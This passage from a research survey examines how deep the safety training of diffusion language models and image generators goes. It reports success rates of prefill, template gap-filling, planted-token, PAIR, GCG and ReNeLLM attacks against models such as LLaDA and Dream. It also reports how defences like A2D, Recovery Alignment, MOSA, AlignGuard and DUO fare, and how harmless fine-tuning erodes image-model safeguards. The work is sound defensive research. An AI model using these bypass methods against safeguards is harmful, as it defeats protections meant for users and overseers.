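
Random masking gives every position equal weight on average, so it might make safety deeper than in an autoregressive model. Experiments by Jeung and colleagues can test this. They gave the three models several kinds of further training, then measured the success rates of prefill attacks and DIJA, a template attack in which the model fills gaps in a harmful text.

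| Further training | Prefill: LLaDA | Prefill: LLaDA 1.5 | Prefill: Dream | Template: LLaDA | Template: LLaDA 1.5 | Template: Dream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6% | 67.7% | 64.0% | 82.9% | 82.7% | 84.4% |
| Refusals as example answers | 65.8% | 66.0% | 34.4% | 79.6% | 80.6% | 85.4% |
| Bound-based preference tuning on safety pairs | 9.0% | 57.3% | 12.7% | 45.0% | 72.5% | 68.1% |
| A2D | 1.9% | 3.8% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 3.5% | 0.0% |

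After training on refusals, LLaDA gave harmful answers to 5.0% of plain requests, down from 14.6%. Both attacks still succeeded about as often as before, so random masking evidently did not make these refusals deep.

A likely reason is that random masking varies which positions the model predicts, but not what kind of text surrounds them. Suppose a refusal has 20 tokens and training hides a random number of them, from 1 to 20. Only about one draw in 20 hides the whole refusal. In the rest, part of the refusal is visible, and the model can often predict the hidden tokens from ordinary language patterns. It learns whether to refuse mainly when little or nothing is visible, as at the start of denoising. It is never trained to produce a refusal when words from a harmful answer are already visible.

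So random masking does spread training over positions, as argued, but it does not spread safety over denoising steps. In an autoregressive model, positions and steps are not separate, because the model generates tokens in order of position.

Bound-based preference tuning covers more situations because the bound on a rejected harmful answer averages over versions with some words visible and others hidden. Training therefore makes harmful continuations less likely when harmful words are already in place. But as with DPO on autoregressive models, it gives the model no examples of what to write there instead.

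The results vary widely. Jeung and colleagues applied the tuning method that produced LLaDA 1.5 to safety pairs. When they started from LLaDA 8B Instruct, the success rate of prefills fell from 69.6% to 9.0%, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that tuning on a bound can only produce shallow alignment. When they started from LLaDA 1.5, however, the tuned model remained easy to bypass, with prefills succeeding 57.3% of the time. It also refused more harmless requests. Its rate of compliance on 70 long prompts that only looked harmful fell from 45.7% to 20.0%.

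Yamabe and Sakuma also tuned LLaDA with DPO on safety pairs, citing the LLaDA 1.5 method. The template attack's success rate fell only from 92.0% to 88.0%, compared with a drop of 38 percentage points in Jeung and colleagues' experiment. So nominally similar training on likelihood bounds can give very different results, and neither group's comparison shows why.

### Training on answers that have already gone wrong

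Yamabe and Sakuma's remedy, Recovery Alignment, resembles training autoregressive models on recovery examples. They mask most of a harmful answer and let the model complete the text. A reward model scores the result for safety and usefulness, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring completions more likely. Training begins with few harmful words left unmasked and gradually increases the number. The model had trouble learning when they started with too many, and it began to get rewards for meaningless text when they set the maximum too high.

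They also ran the same reinforcement learning from fully masked answers, which gives an unusually clean comparison. The following are attack success rates for LLaDA 8B Instruct, by the approximate number of planted words:

| Further training | No attack | 1 word | 4 words | 8 words | 16 words | 32 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 17.3% | 44.0% | 68.7% | 88.7% | 96.7% |
| DPO | 4.3% | 10.0% | 26.0% | 51.7% | 81.7% | 95.3% |
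| Reinforcement learning from fully masked answers | 1.7% | 7.3% | 22.0% | 49.0% | 76.7% | 92.3% |
| Recovery Alignment | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 3.0% | 8.3% | 50.7% |

The last two rows use the same reward model, training algorithm and method of estimating likelihood. Changing only the starting point cut the success rate at 16 words from 76.7% to 8.3%. Recovery Alignment was much less effective against disguised requests. ReNeLLM, an attack that rewords a request and hides it in another task, still succeeded 72.3% of the time, down from 92.7%. Average performance on 11 general benchmarks did not fall, although the score on programming problems dropped from 22.0 to 17.1.

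This experiment estimates an answer's likelihood as the probability that the model would predict the whole answer in a single step from the starting text. If seeing some words of the answer never makes its other words less likely, the logarithm of this probability is a lower bound on the log-likelihood, but it is looser than the usual bound, which accounts for words revealed along the way. The estimate uses no random masks, so it has no variance from sampling them.

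Yamabe and Sakuma's published theorem divides this logarithm by the number of steps, which cannot be right in general. Suppose an answer has two words, each with a probability of 0.5 whatever else is visible, and the model takes two steps. The likelihood is 0.25, but the published inequality requires it to be at least 0.5. The error does not affect Recovery Alignment, because its training uses the probability without the division.

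A looser bound than LLaDA 1.5's was therefore good enough to teach a model to recover from 16 harmful words, though a tighter estimate might have done better. The starting text had such a large effect that any study of likelihood estimates would have to keep it fixed.

### Stopping at any position

Like ordinary training, A2D (Any-Order, Any-Step Defense) hides random parts of each answer. If the answer is harmful, Jeung and colleagues train the model to put an end-of-text marker in every hidden position. For safe answers, including refusals, the model learns to restore the original words, as in ordinary training. Because the hidden parts vary at random, the model learns to stop at any stage of completing a harmful answer.

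The method does not compare likelihoods. Its loss for safe answers is closely related to the usual likelihood bound. For harmful answers, the visible words come from one text and the targets from another, so the loss does not bound the harmful answer's likelihood or correspond to the likelihood of any single text.

A2D cut the template attack's success rate from 82.9% to 1.3% on LLaDA and from 84.4% to 0.0% on Dream. The rate stayed low under five decoding orders, and the highest was 3.8%, on LLaDA 1.5. The divergence from the base model also stayed high throughout denoising. In a harder test, the models received a harmful answer with only one sentence missing, and the success rate was still close to zero.

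Comparing A2D with refusal training shows how much the training target matters, because both methods mask text at random and refusal training used the harmful part of the same dataset. The comparison with bound-based preference tuning is less controlled, because that model was trained on different safety data. A2D was weaker when the harm was less visible in the text. On LLaDA, PAIR attacks still succeeded 12.3% of the time and ReNeLLM attacks 16.7%.

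A2D had a small but uneven effect on ordinary use. It caused no refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous. On the 70 long harmless prompts, LLaDA's compliance fell from 55.7% to 47.1%, while LLaDA 1.5's rose from 45.7% to 54.3%. The marker's probability at the first step can also serve as an alarm. Stopping whenever this probability exceeded 0.8 made LLaDA 1.5's refusals up to 19.3 times as fast, but modestly increased refusals of harmless requests.

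### Refusing in the middle

Xie, Song and Luo (2025) found in *Where to Start Alignment?* that LLaDA tends to fill in its answers roughly from left to right, although its architecture doesn't require this. An attacker who can only change the prompt therefore has much more influence over the beginning of an answer than over its middle. The GCG attack produced a chosen phrase at the start of the answer 33% of the time, but only 2% of the time at the thirtieth token.

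Their method, MOSA, trains the model to write a refusal somewhere between tokens 20 and 60, followed by an end marker. Let $p_\theta(s_j\mid k+j-1)$ be the probability that the model puts the $j$th word of a phrase $s$ at position $k+j-1$. The score of a phrase is its total log-probability at the best starting position $k$ in this range:

$$R(s)=\max_k\sum_j \log p_\theta(s_j\mid k+j-1).$$

Training raises a refusal phrase's score relative to a harmful phrase's, with a KL penalty to preserve other abilities. This score is a sum over a few words in a single prediction and does not bound the likelihood of the whole answer.

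Xie and colleagues compared MOSA, which trains the middle tokens, with the same training aimed at the first tokens. Eight attacks on AdvBench requests succeeded 65% to 80% of the time on the original model, according to the researchers' own judge. Training the first tokens reduced this to 22% to 36%, and MOSA reduced it to 4% to 14%. Scores on mathematics, general knowledge and programming fell by at most 2.4 points. Both versions used the same kind of score in training, so the difference came from the position of the refusal.

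All eight attacks worked through the prompt. When Yamabe and Sakuma instead planted 16 harmful words in the answer of a model trained with MOSA, the attack succeeded 79.7% of the time, almost as often as against a model trained with ordinary DPO. They trained their MOSA model on different data, which may have weakened it. They attribute the failure to training that starts from fully masked answers. A safeguard can therefore extend well into the text but work only in the first steps of denoising.

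### LLaDA before and after preference tuning

Comparing LLaDA 8B Instruct with LLaDA 1.5 shows what bound-based preference tuning did to existing safeguards. Three groups tested both:

| Researchers | Test | LLaDA 8B Instruct | LLaDA 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yamabe and Sakuma | Plain requests | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Yamabe and Sakuma | 4 planted words | 44.0% | 35.0% |
| Yamabe and Sakuma | 16 planted words | 88.7% | 87.3% |
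| Yamabe and Sakuma | PAIR | 44.3% | 45.3% |
| Jeung and colleagues | Plain requests | 14.6% | 12.7% |
| Jeung and colleagues | PAIR | 77.5% | 70.6% |
| Jeung and colleagues | Prefill | 69.6% | 67.7% |
| He and colleagues | Plain requests | 15% | 10% |
| He and colleagues | PAIR | 18% | 16% |
| He and colleagues | Requests hidden in other tasks | 86% | 87% |

LLaDA 1.5 was slightly safer in most tests, but the advantage almost disappeared under the strongest attacks. Preference tuning on a likelihood bound did not noticeably damage the model's safeguards or make them deeper.

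This is weak evidence about safety training on a likelihood bound, because almost none of Zhu and colleagues' preference pairs concerned safety. Neither those pairs nor the attack results support the ranking in *Re-Mask and Redirect* (2026), which treats LLaDA 1.5 as having the strongest safety alignment of the three models because it alone had preference tuning after supervised fine-tuning.

Other training can quickly weaken these safeguards. When Jeung and colleagues fine-tuned the models only on safe, helpful answers, harmful responses to plain requests rose from 14.6% to 44.0% on LLaDA and from 12.7% to 45.6% on LLaDA 1.5. Both models' safeguards weakened about equally easily.

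Dream was much better at refusing plain requests, complying with only 0.2% of them, but this rose to 31.5% after the same fine-tuning. It may have inherited some of its refusals from Qwen2.5, the autoregressive model whose weights it started from, and it may also have had better safety data. Its refusals held up no better against the template attack, which succeeded 84.4% of the time. Starting from an autoregressive model also affects how Dream decodes. When Jeung and colleagues made it generate text from right to left, it wrote mostly end markers, which lowered attack success rates without any real gain in safety.

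### Changing the order, and the missing experiment

Jeung and colleagues tested LLaDA and LLaDA 1.5 under five decoding orders, and their results bear on the argument that lowering a bound closes only some routes to a harmful answer. With the usual confidence-based order, the PAIR attack succeeded 76.3% of the time on LLaDA and 70.0% on LLaDA 1.5. With each of the other four orders, the two success rates were within 2.5 points of each other, and in three of them PAIR succeeded slightly more often on LLaDA 1.5.

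This matches the argument's prediction, since the benefit of bound-based tuning appears mainly under the usual order. But the differences are small enough to be due to chance, and LLaDA 1.5 was trained on very few safety pairs. A stronger test would apply all five orders to the version of LLaDA they tuned on safety pairs, for which they report results only under the usual order.

No published experiment appears to change only the likelihood estimate used in safety training and then measure how easily that training is bypassed. Yamabe and Sakuma changed only the attacker's likelihood estimate. The other comparisons changed the starting text, the training target or the position of the refusal, often along with the data.

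Existing methods would be enough for such an experiment. Researchers could repeat Zhu and colleagues' comparison of sample numbers using safety pairs, then plant four harmful words in each model's answers. Success rates on that test ranged from 1.3% to 44.0% across the training methods that Yamabe and Sakuma compared, so the test should be sensitive enough to reveal a sizeable effect of the estimate.

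## How well the safety training of image diffusion models lasts

Most safety tests of text diffusion models attack a finished model. Image generators also face a risk from further training, because people often fine-tune them on their own pictures to get a particular style or subject. Fine-tuning a language model can undo its refusals even when the data are harmless. Researchers have found the same effect in image models, but the largest test covers only safety methods that use no preference likelihood.

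### What replaces a refusal

An image diffusion model works on the whole picture at every step, so it has no equivalent of the few opening words that a language model can use to refuse any request. Because it returns a picture for every prompt, developers have to choose what it should draw instead of the harmful content.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *AlignGuard*, tried the closest equivalents of a refusal on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Before training, automatic classifiers flagged 51% of the model's pictures for a set of unsafe prompts. Training the model to prefer a black image cut this to 21%, and training it to prefer the unsafe picture with a warning sign over it cut it to 16%. Training it to prefer an ordinary safe picture with a similar composition worked best, at 7%. The black image probably did worse because it differs from the unsafe picture in every respect, so comparing the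 two doesn't show what made the picture unsafe.

Safety training can be shallow in an image model even though the model generates no first word for safety to depend on. Training may change only some denoising steps, such as the late ones that add detail to a layout. It may change only how the model responds to certain words, so that it can still draw the harmful content when the prompt is worded differently. Or it may change weights that later training easily overwrites.

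### Safety training with Diffusion-DPO

To make preference pairs for AlignGuard, Liu and colleagues started with 723 harmful concepts in seven categories, such as violence, hate and self-harm. A language model wrote an unsafe prompt about a concept, then rewrote it to remove the harm while changing as little else as possible. The image model they wanted to align then generated an image from each prompt. This produced 23,690 pairs, and they used 15,690 of them for training.

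If $x_u$ and $x_s$ are the unsafe and safe prompts, and $y_u$ and $y_s$ their pictures, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_s\succ y_u\mid x_u)+\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_s\succ y_u\mid x_s).$$

Both terms are Diffusion-DPO losses, which compare denoising errors on the two pictures. The first teaches the model to draw the safe picture even for the unsafe prompt. The second was meant to preserve the model's response to safe prompts, but it also improved safety. Without it, the classifiers flagged 16% of pictures instead of 7%.

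The researchers trained a separate LoRA adapter for each of the seven categories and then merged them. For each neuron, they checked which adapter responded most strongly to each of 100 unsafe prompts and kept the weights of the adapter that did so most often. With the merged adapter, 4% to 9% of pictures in each category were still flagged, compared with 16% to 22% for a single adapter trained on all seven categories.

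AlignGuard was compared with three methods that don't use preference pairs. SLD steers each picture away from unwanted concepts during sampling, while ESD and UCE change the model's weights to erase those concepts. I2P and Unsafe Diffusion are sets of unsafe prompts written by people. The CLIPScores are for harmless prompts.

| Method on Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Flagged, AlignGuard's test prompts | Flagged, I2P | Flagged, Unsafe Diffusion | CLIPScore |
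|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 36% | 52% | 33.5 |
| SLD | 27% | 19% | 30% | 32.2 |
| ESD | 22% | 25% | 21% | 29.6 |
| UCE | 33% | 30% | 38% | 32.0 |
| AlignGuard | 7% | 11% | 16% | 32.3 |

AlignGuard had an advantage because it learnt from thousands of pictures, while the other methods received only the names of the seven categories. When the researchers gave UCE all 723 concepts, only 2% of its pictures for AlignGuard's test prompts were flagged, but its CLIPScore fell to 3.1, meaning that its pictures barely matched the prompts, harmful or not.

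AlignGuard also resisted four kinds of adversarial prompt, which look harmless but lead to unsafe pictures. The classifiers flagged 43% to 67% of the untuned model's pictures, 21% to 43% of ESD's and 7% to 12% of AlignGuard's. So the safety training did not depend only on obviously harmful words.

### Removing what the model can draw

Park, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models*, criticise methods that teach a model to treat an unsafe prompt like a safe one, because the model can still generate the unsafe content and developers can't anticipate every wording that produces it. Their method, DUO, aims to remove the unsafe visual features from the model.

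To make each pair, the researchers generated an unsafe picture, added enough noise to blur its details, and denoised it towards a safe version. The two pictures share their rough composition, so they differ mostly in the unsafe content. The researchers used 256 pairs for nudity and 256 for violence, which they split into blood, suffering, guns and horror. For nudity, using more than 64 pairs made little difference. They did not train the cross-attention layers, which connect the prompt to the picture, so that the result would depend less on the prompt's wording.

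DUO adds a term to the Diffusion-DPO loss:

$$\lambda\,\|\epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_T)-\epsilon_\theta(y_T)\|^2.$$

Here $y_T$ is pure noise, $\epsilon_\theta$ and $\epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are the noise predictions of the tuned and reference models, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the term. The term discourages changes to the first denoising step, whereas safety training in autoregressive models changes the first tokens most. Without it, strong training made pictures for ordinary prompts unrecognisable. The researchers did not measure how the change was spread over the remaining steps.

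On Stable Diffusion 1.4, DUO blocked nudity in nearly 90% of attempts across two methods for finding adversarial prompts and one attack that used the model's weights. When the methods changed ordinary pictures by a similar amount, DUO resisted these attacks better than the erasure methods ESD, UCE and SPM. It did less well on violence, which varies more in appearance.

One argument is that lowering a likelihood bound may leave some routes to an output open. The attack with access to the weights searches for such routes directly, by learning a new input that leads the protected model back to the removed content. DUO's success against this attack suggests that training had closed most of them. However, the model often produced corrupted pictures under the attack, and the test counted these as successful defences.

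A weaker KL penalty made DUO harder to bypass but changed ordinary pictures more, and the researchers recommend halving the penalty to defend against attackers with access to the weights. This is some evidence that staying close to the original model can make safety shallower.

In *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Lei, Bai and colleagues (2025) show that the preference labels, not the Diffusion-DPO loss itself, determine whether training makes a model safer. They train with 1,000 simulated user profiles. For a harmful prompt, the preferred image is the safe one if the profile bans the concept and the harmful one if the profile allows it. The model receives the profile through an adapter while its original weights stay frozen, so changing the profile or removing the adapter changes which images it generates.

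Liu and colleagues recommend merging AlignGuard's adapter into the weights before release, so that nobody can leave it out. Merging wouldn't help with models whose original weights are already public, such as Stable Diffusion 1.5, and it doesn't protect against further training. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Park and colleagues fine-tuned their protected models to see whether the safety lasted.

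### Harmless training that undoes safety

Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025), in *SPQR*, tested exactly this for 11 safety methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5. All of them erase concepts or edit the model in some other way, and none uses preference tuning. The researchers imagine a company that adapts a safe model to a customer's harmless pictures and weakens its safety without noticing. They fine-tuned each protected model in three ways:

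- **Light:** LoRA adapters, for 1 to 3 passes over the data.
- **Moderate:** only the cross-attention layers, for 3 to 8 passes.
- **Full:** every weight of the denoising network, for 10 to 20 passes.

The general training data were about 5,000 captioned everyday photographs. Other runs used captions in Arabic, Spanish, French or Hindi, or specialised pictures such as artwork and medical scans. Two automatic detectors then checked the models' pictures for harmful content. On 250 pictures that people had labelled, the detectors wrongly flagged 10% of the safe ones and missed 11% of the unsafe ones.

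If $\Delta_h$ is the rise in harmfulness after fine-tuning, the benchmark defines robustness as

$$R=\frac{1}{1+e^{\Delta_h}}.$$

By this formula, a model whose safety doesn't change should score 0.5. But SalUn, one of the erasure methods, scored 1.000 after light fine-tuning. Its harmfulness before fine-tuning was only 0.2 out of 100, so even a fall to zero would give a score of 0.55. The published scores therefore can't be converted into percentages of safety lost. They can still rank the methods, with a higher score meaning that more of the safety lasted.

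| Method | Safety before | Light | Moderate | Full | Full, other languages | Full, specialised pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RECE | 0.938 | 0.980 | 0.942 | 0.980 | 0.740 | 0.855 |
| UCE | 0.926 | 0.819 | 0.786 | 0.942 | 0.571 | 0.846 |
| SalUn | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.869 | 0.726 | 0.550 | 0.872 |
| EraseDiff | 0.988 | 0.942 | 0.692 | 0.726 | 0.502 | 0.865 |
| ESD | 0.936 | 0.950 | 0.657 | 0.684 | 0.291 | 0.652 |
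| SPM | 0.920 | 0.571 | 0.619 | 0.684 | 0.363 | 0.604 |
| MACE | 0.996 | 0.670 | 0.670 | 0.657 | 0.756 | 0.819 |
| Scissorhands | 0.996 | 0.960 | 0.712 | 0.477 | 0.464 | 0.822 |
| STEREO | 0.992 | 0.923 | 0.549 | 0.383 | 0.340 | 0.826 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.894 | 0.087 | 0.120 | 0.159 | 0.138 | 0.292 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 0.884 | 0.146 | 0.113 | 0.149 | 0.259 | 0.335 |

A model's safety before fine-tuning poorly predicted how well that safety would last. STEREO and Scissorhands were among the safest methods at first, but they lost much more safety in full fine-tuning than RECE and UCE, which started out less safe. For most methods, fine-tuning with captions in other languages reduced safety more than fine-tuning with English ones, while specialised pictures reduced it less for many methods.

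Light fine-tuning did the least damage for most methods. Alam and colleagues attribute this to the small number of directions in which LoRA can change the weights, and found that larger adapters did more harm. But the light runs were also much shorter than the full ones, so the three settings don't separate the effect of LoRA from the effect of shorter training.

The researchers call the failure silent because pictures for ordinary prompts usually got better. FID, which measures how far generated pictures differ statistically from real ones, fell by 64 points for Forget-Me-Not and by only 1.4 for RECE. This suggests that if a method works partly by damaging the network, ordinary training may repair the damage and bring the harmful content back with everything else. But this can't fully explain the loss of safety, since SalUn kept much more of its safety than Forget-Me-Not even though its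 FID fell by 54 points.

Newer models had the same problem. On SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, UCE again lasted better than ESD. Repeating the safety procedure after fine-tuning restored 86% of the original safety for RECE, 81% for ESD and 60% for Forget-Me-Not.

### Resistance to attack and resistance to training

*The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues, July 2026) compared nine methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. It used four sets of adversarial prompts and one set of openly sexual ones, and counted an attack as successful if a detector found nudity. The unprotected model's average attack success rate was 67.6%. The paper also measured accuracy with TIFA, which uses questions about each picture to check whether it has the objects, colours and numbers in the prompt. The last column below gives the robustness scores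 from *SPQR* after full fine-tuning on general data.

| Method | What it changes | Attack success rate | TIFA | Robustness to fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | 67.6% | 76.3 | not tested |
| SLD | sampling | 59.8% | 73.9 | not tested |
| Safe-CLIP | text encoder | 38.1% | 60.1 | not tested |
| SafeR-CLIP | text encoder | 35.1% | 60.7 | not tested |
| RECE | denoising network | 18.1% | 74.8 | 0.980 |
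| MACE | denoising network | 7.4% | 62.6 | 0.657 |
| STEREO | denoising network | 2.5% | 69.9 | 0.383 |
| SAGE | text encoder | 1.2% | 75.4 | not tested |
| DES | text encoder | 1.0% | 71.6 | not tested |
| AdvUnlearn | text encoder | 0.4% | 63.1 | 0.159 |

The text encoder turns the prompt into numbers that guide the denoising network. Methods that change the encoder had some of the lowest and some of the highest attack success rates, so the component a method changes does not by itself determine how easily people can bypass the method.

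AdvUnlearn had a low attack success rate, but it pushed the encoded versions of different harmless prompts closer together, reducing their spread to about 0.7 of its original value, and the model became worse at drawing what people asked for. SAGE, the researchers' own method, adds training terms that preserve the spread and the similarities between prompts, and it lost less than one point on TIFA.

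The four methods in both studies rank in exactly the opposite order under attack and after full fine-tuning. AdvUnlearn was the hardest to bypass and the easiest to undo, and RECE was the opposite. Four methods are too few to establish a general trade-off, and SalUn doesn't fit the pattern. Yousaf and colleagues report an average attack success rate of 3.0% for SalUn on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and it also lasted fairly well in fine-tuning. But the reversal shows that a low attack success rate is not evidence that safety will survive further training.

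Fine-tuning and adversarial prompts are even harder to withstand together. When Alam and colleagues used adversarial prompts on the models they had fully fine-tuned, ESD's robustness score was 0.020, compared with 0.684 on ordinary harmful prompts, and UCE's was 0.384, compared with 0.942. RECE still scored 0.727.

### Are methods trained on a bound more fragile?

AlignGuard, DUO and the personalised method all use Diffusion-DPO, so they learn from a bound on the likelihood. The 11 methods in *SPQR* and the nine in the main 2026 comparison use no preference likelihood. UCE, for example, calculates new cross-attention weights from a formula. ESD trains the network to predict the same noise for an unsafe prompt as it would with no prompt. Diffusion-DPO also uses noise predictions, but ESD never estimates how likely the model is to produce a particular picture.

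Hu, Jiang and Gong (2025), in *SafeText*, don't use pictures in training at all. They train only the text encoder $\tau_\theta$, starting from the original $\tau_{\mathrm{ref}}$, to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{safe}}\big[d(\tau_\theta(x),\tau_{\mathrm{ref}}(x))\big]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{unsafe}}\big[d(\tau_\theta(x),\tau_{\mathrm{ref}}(x))\big],$$

where $d$ is the distance between two encoded prompts. Safe prompts stay where they were and unsafe ones move away. On four sets of unsafe prompts written without an attack algorithm, this reduced the number of exposed body parts by 98.7% to 99.4%. Their comparison covers six other methods, again without any preference tuning.

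Several experiments compare the two groups directly. Their results disagree, and in each one the researchers' own method did best. AlignGuard beat SLD, ESD and UCE on plain unsafe prompts, and beat ESD on adversarial ones. DUO beat ESD, UCE and SPM. Lei and colleagues report that their personalised method, under restrictive profiles, suppressed harmful content better than SLD, ESD and UCE. But when Yousaf and colleagues tested AlignGuard against SAGE on Stable Diffusion 2.1, attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time against AlignGuard and 12.2% against SAGE, with almost equal TIFA scores.

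The comparison with SAGE isn't fair, because AlignGuard covers seven kinds of harm while the test counted only nudity. The 36.5% is far above the 7% to 12% that AlignGuard's developers measured. They used a different version of Stable Diffusion, different prompts and broader detectors, so neither figure is a general measure of how easy AlignGuard is to bypass.

These results give no consistent sign that training on a bound makes safety easier to bypass. They don't show whether it makes safety easier to lose, since none of these studies applied the same fine-tuning to both groups. The methods in *SPQR* ranged from very durable to very fragile even though none used a preference likelihood, so safety training can be fragile without a bound. Even if AlignGuard turned out to lose its safety quickly, the bound would not be the obvious cause.

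Which layers a method changes to make the model safe may matter more. Alam and colleagues suggest that the durable methods spread safety across many layers, but UCE lasted well although it edits only the cross-attention weights. UCE scored 0.786 when the researchers fine-tuned only the cross-attention layers and 0.942 when they fine-tuned the whole network for longer. DUO leaves those layers unchanged, so it might survive fine-tuning of them better for a reason unrelated to its use of a bound.

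Researchers could separate these explanations by training identical adapters on AlignGuard's pairs with two objectives. One would be Diffusion-DPO. The other would train the model's noise prediction for the unsafe prompt to match the original model's prediction for the safe prompt, which involves no likelihood comparison. If both models began equally safe and then went through the three kinds of fine-tuning in *SPQR*, a difference in how long their safety lasted would come from the objective rather than the pictures or the layers. The objectives differ in more than their use of a bound, so researchers would need a further comparison to isolate the effect of the likelihood estimate's quality. For example, they could vary the number of noise samples in Diffusion-DPO.
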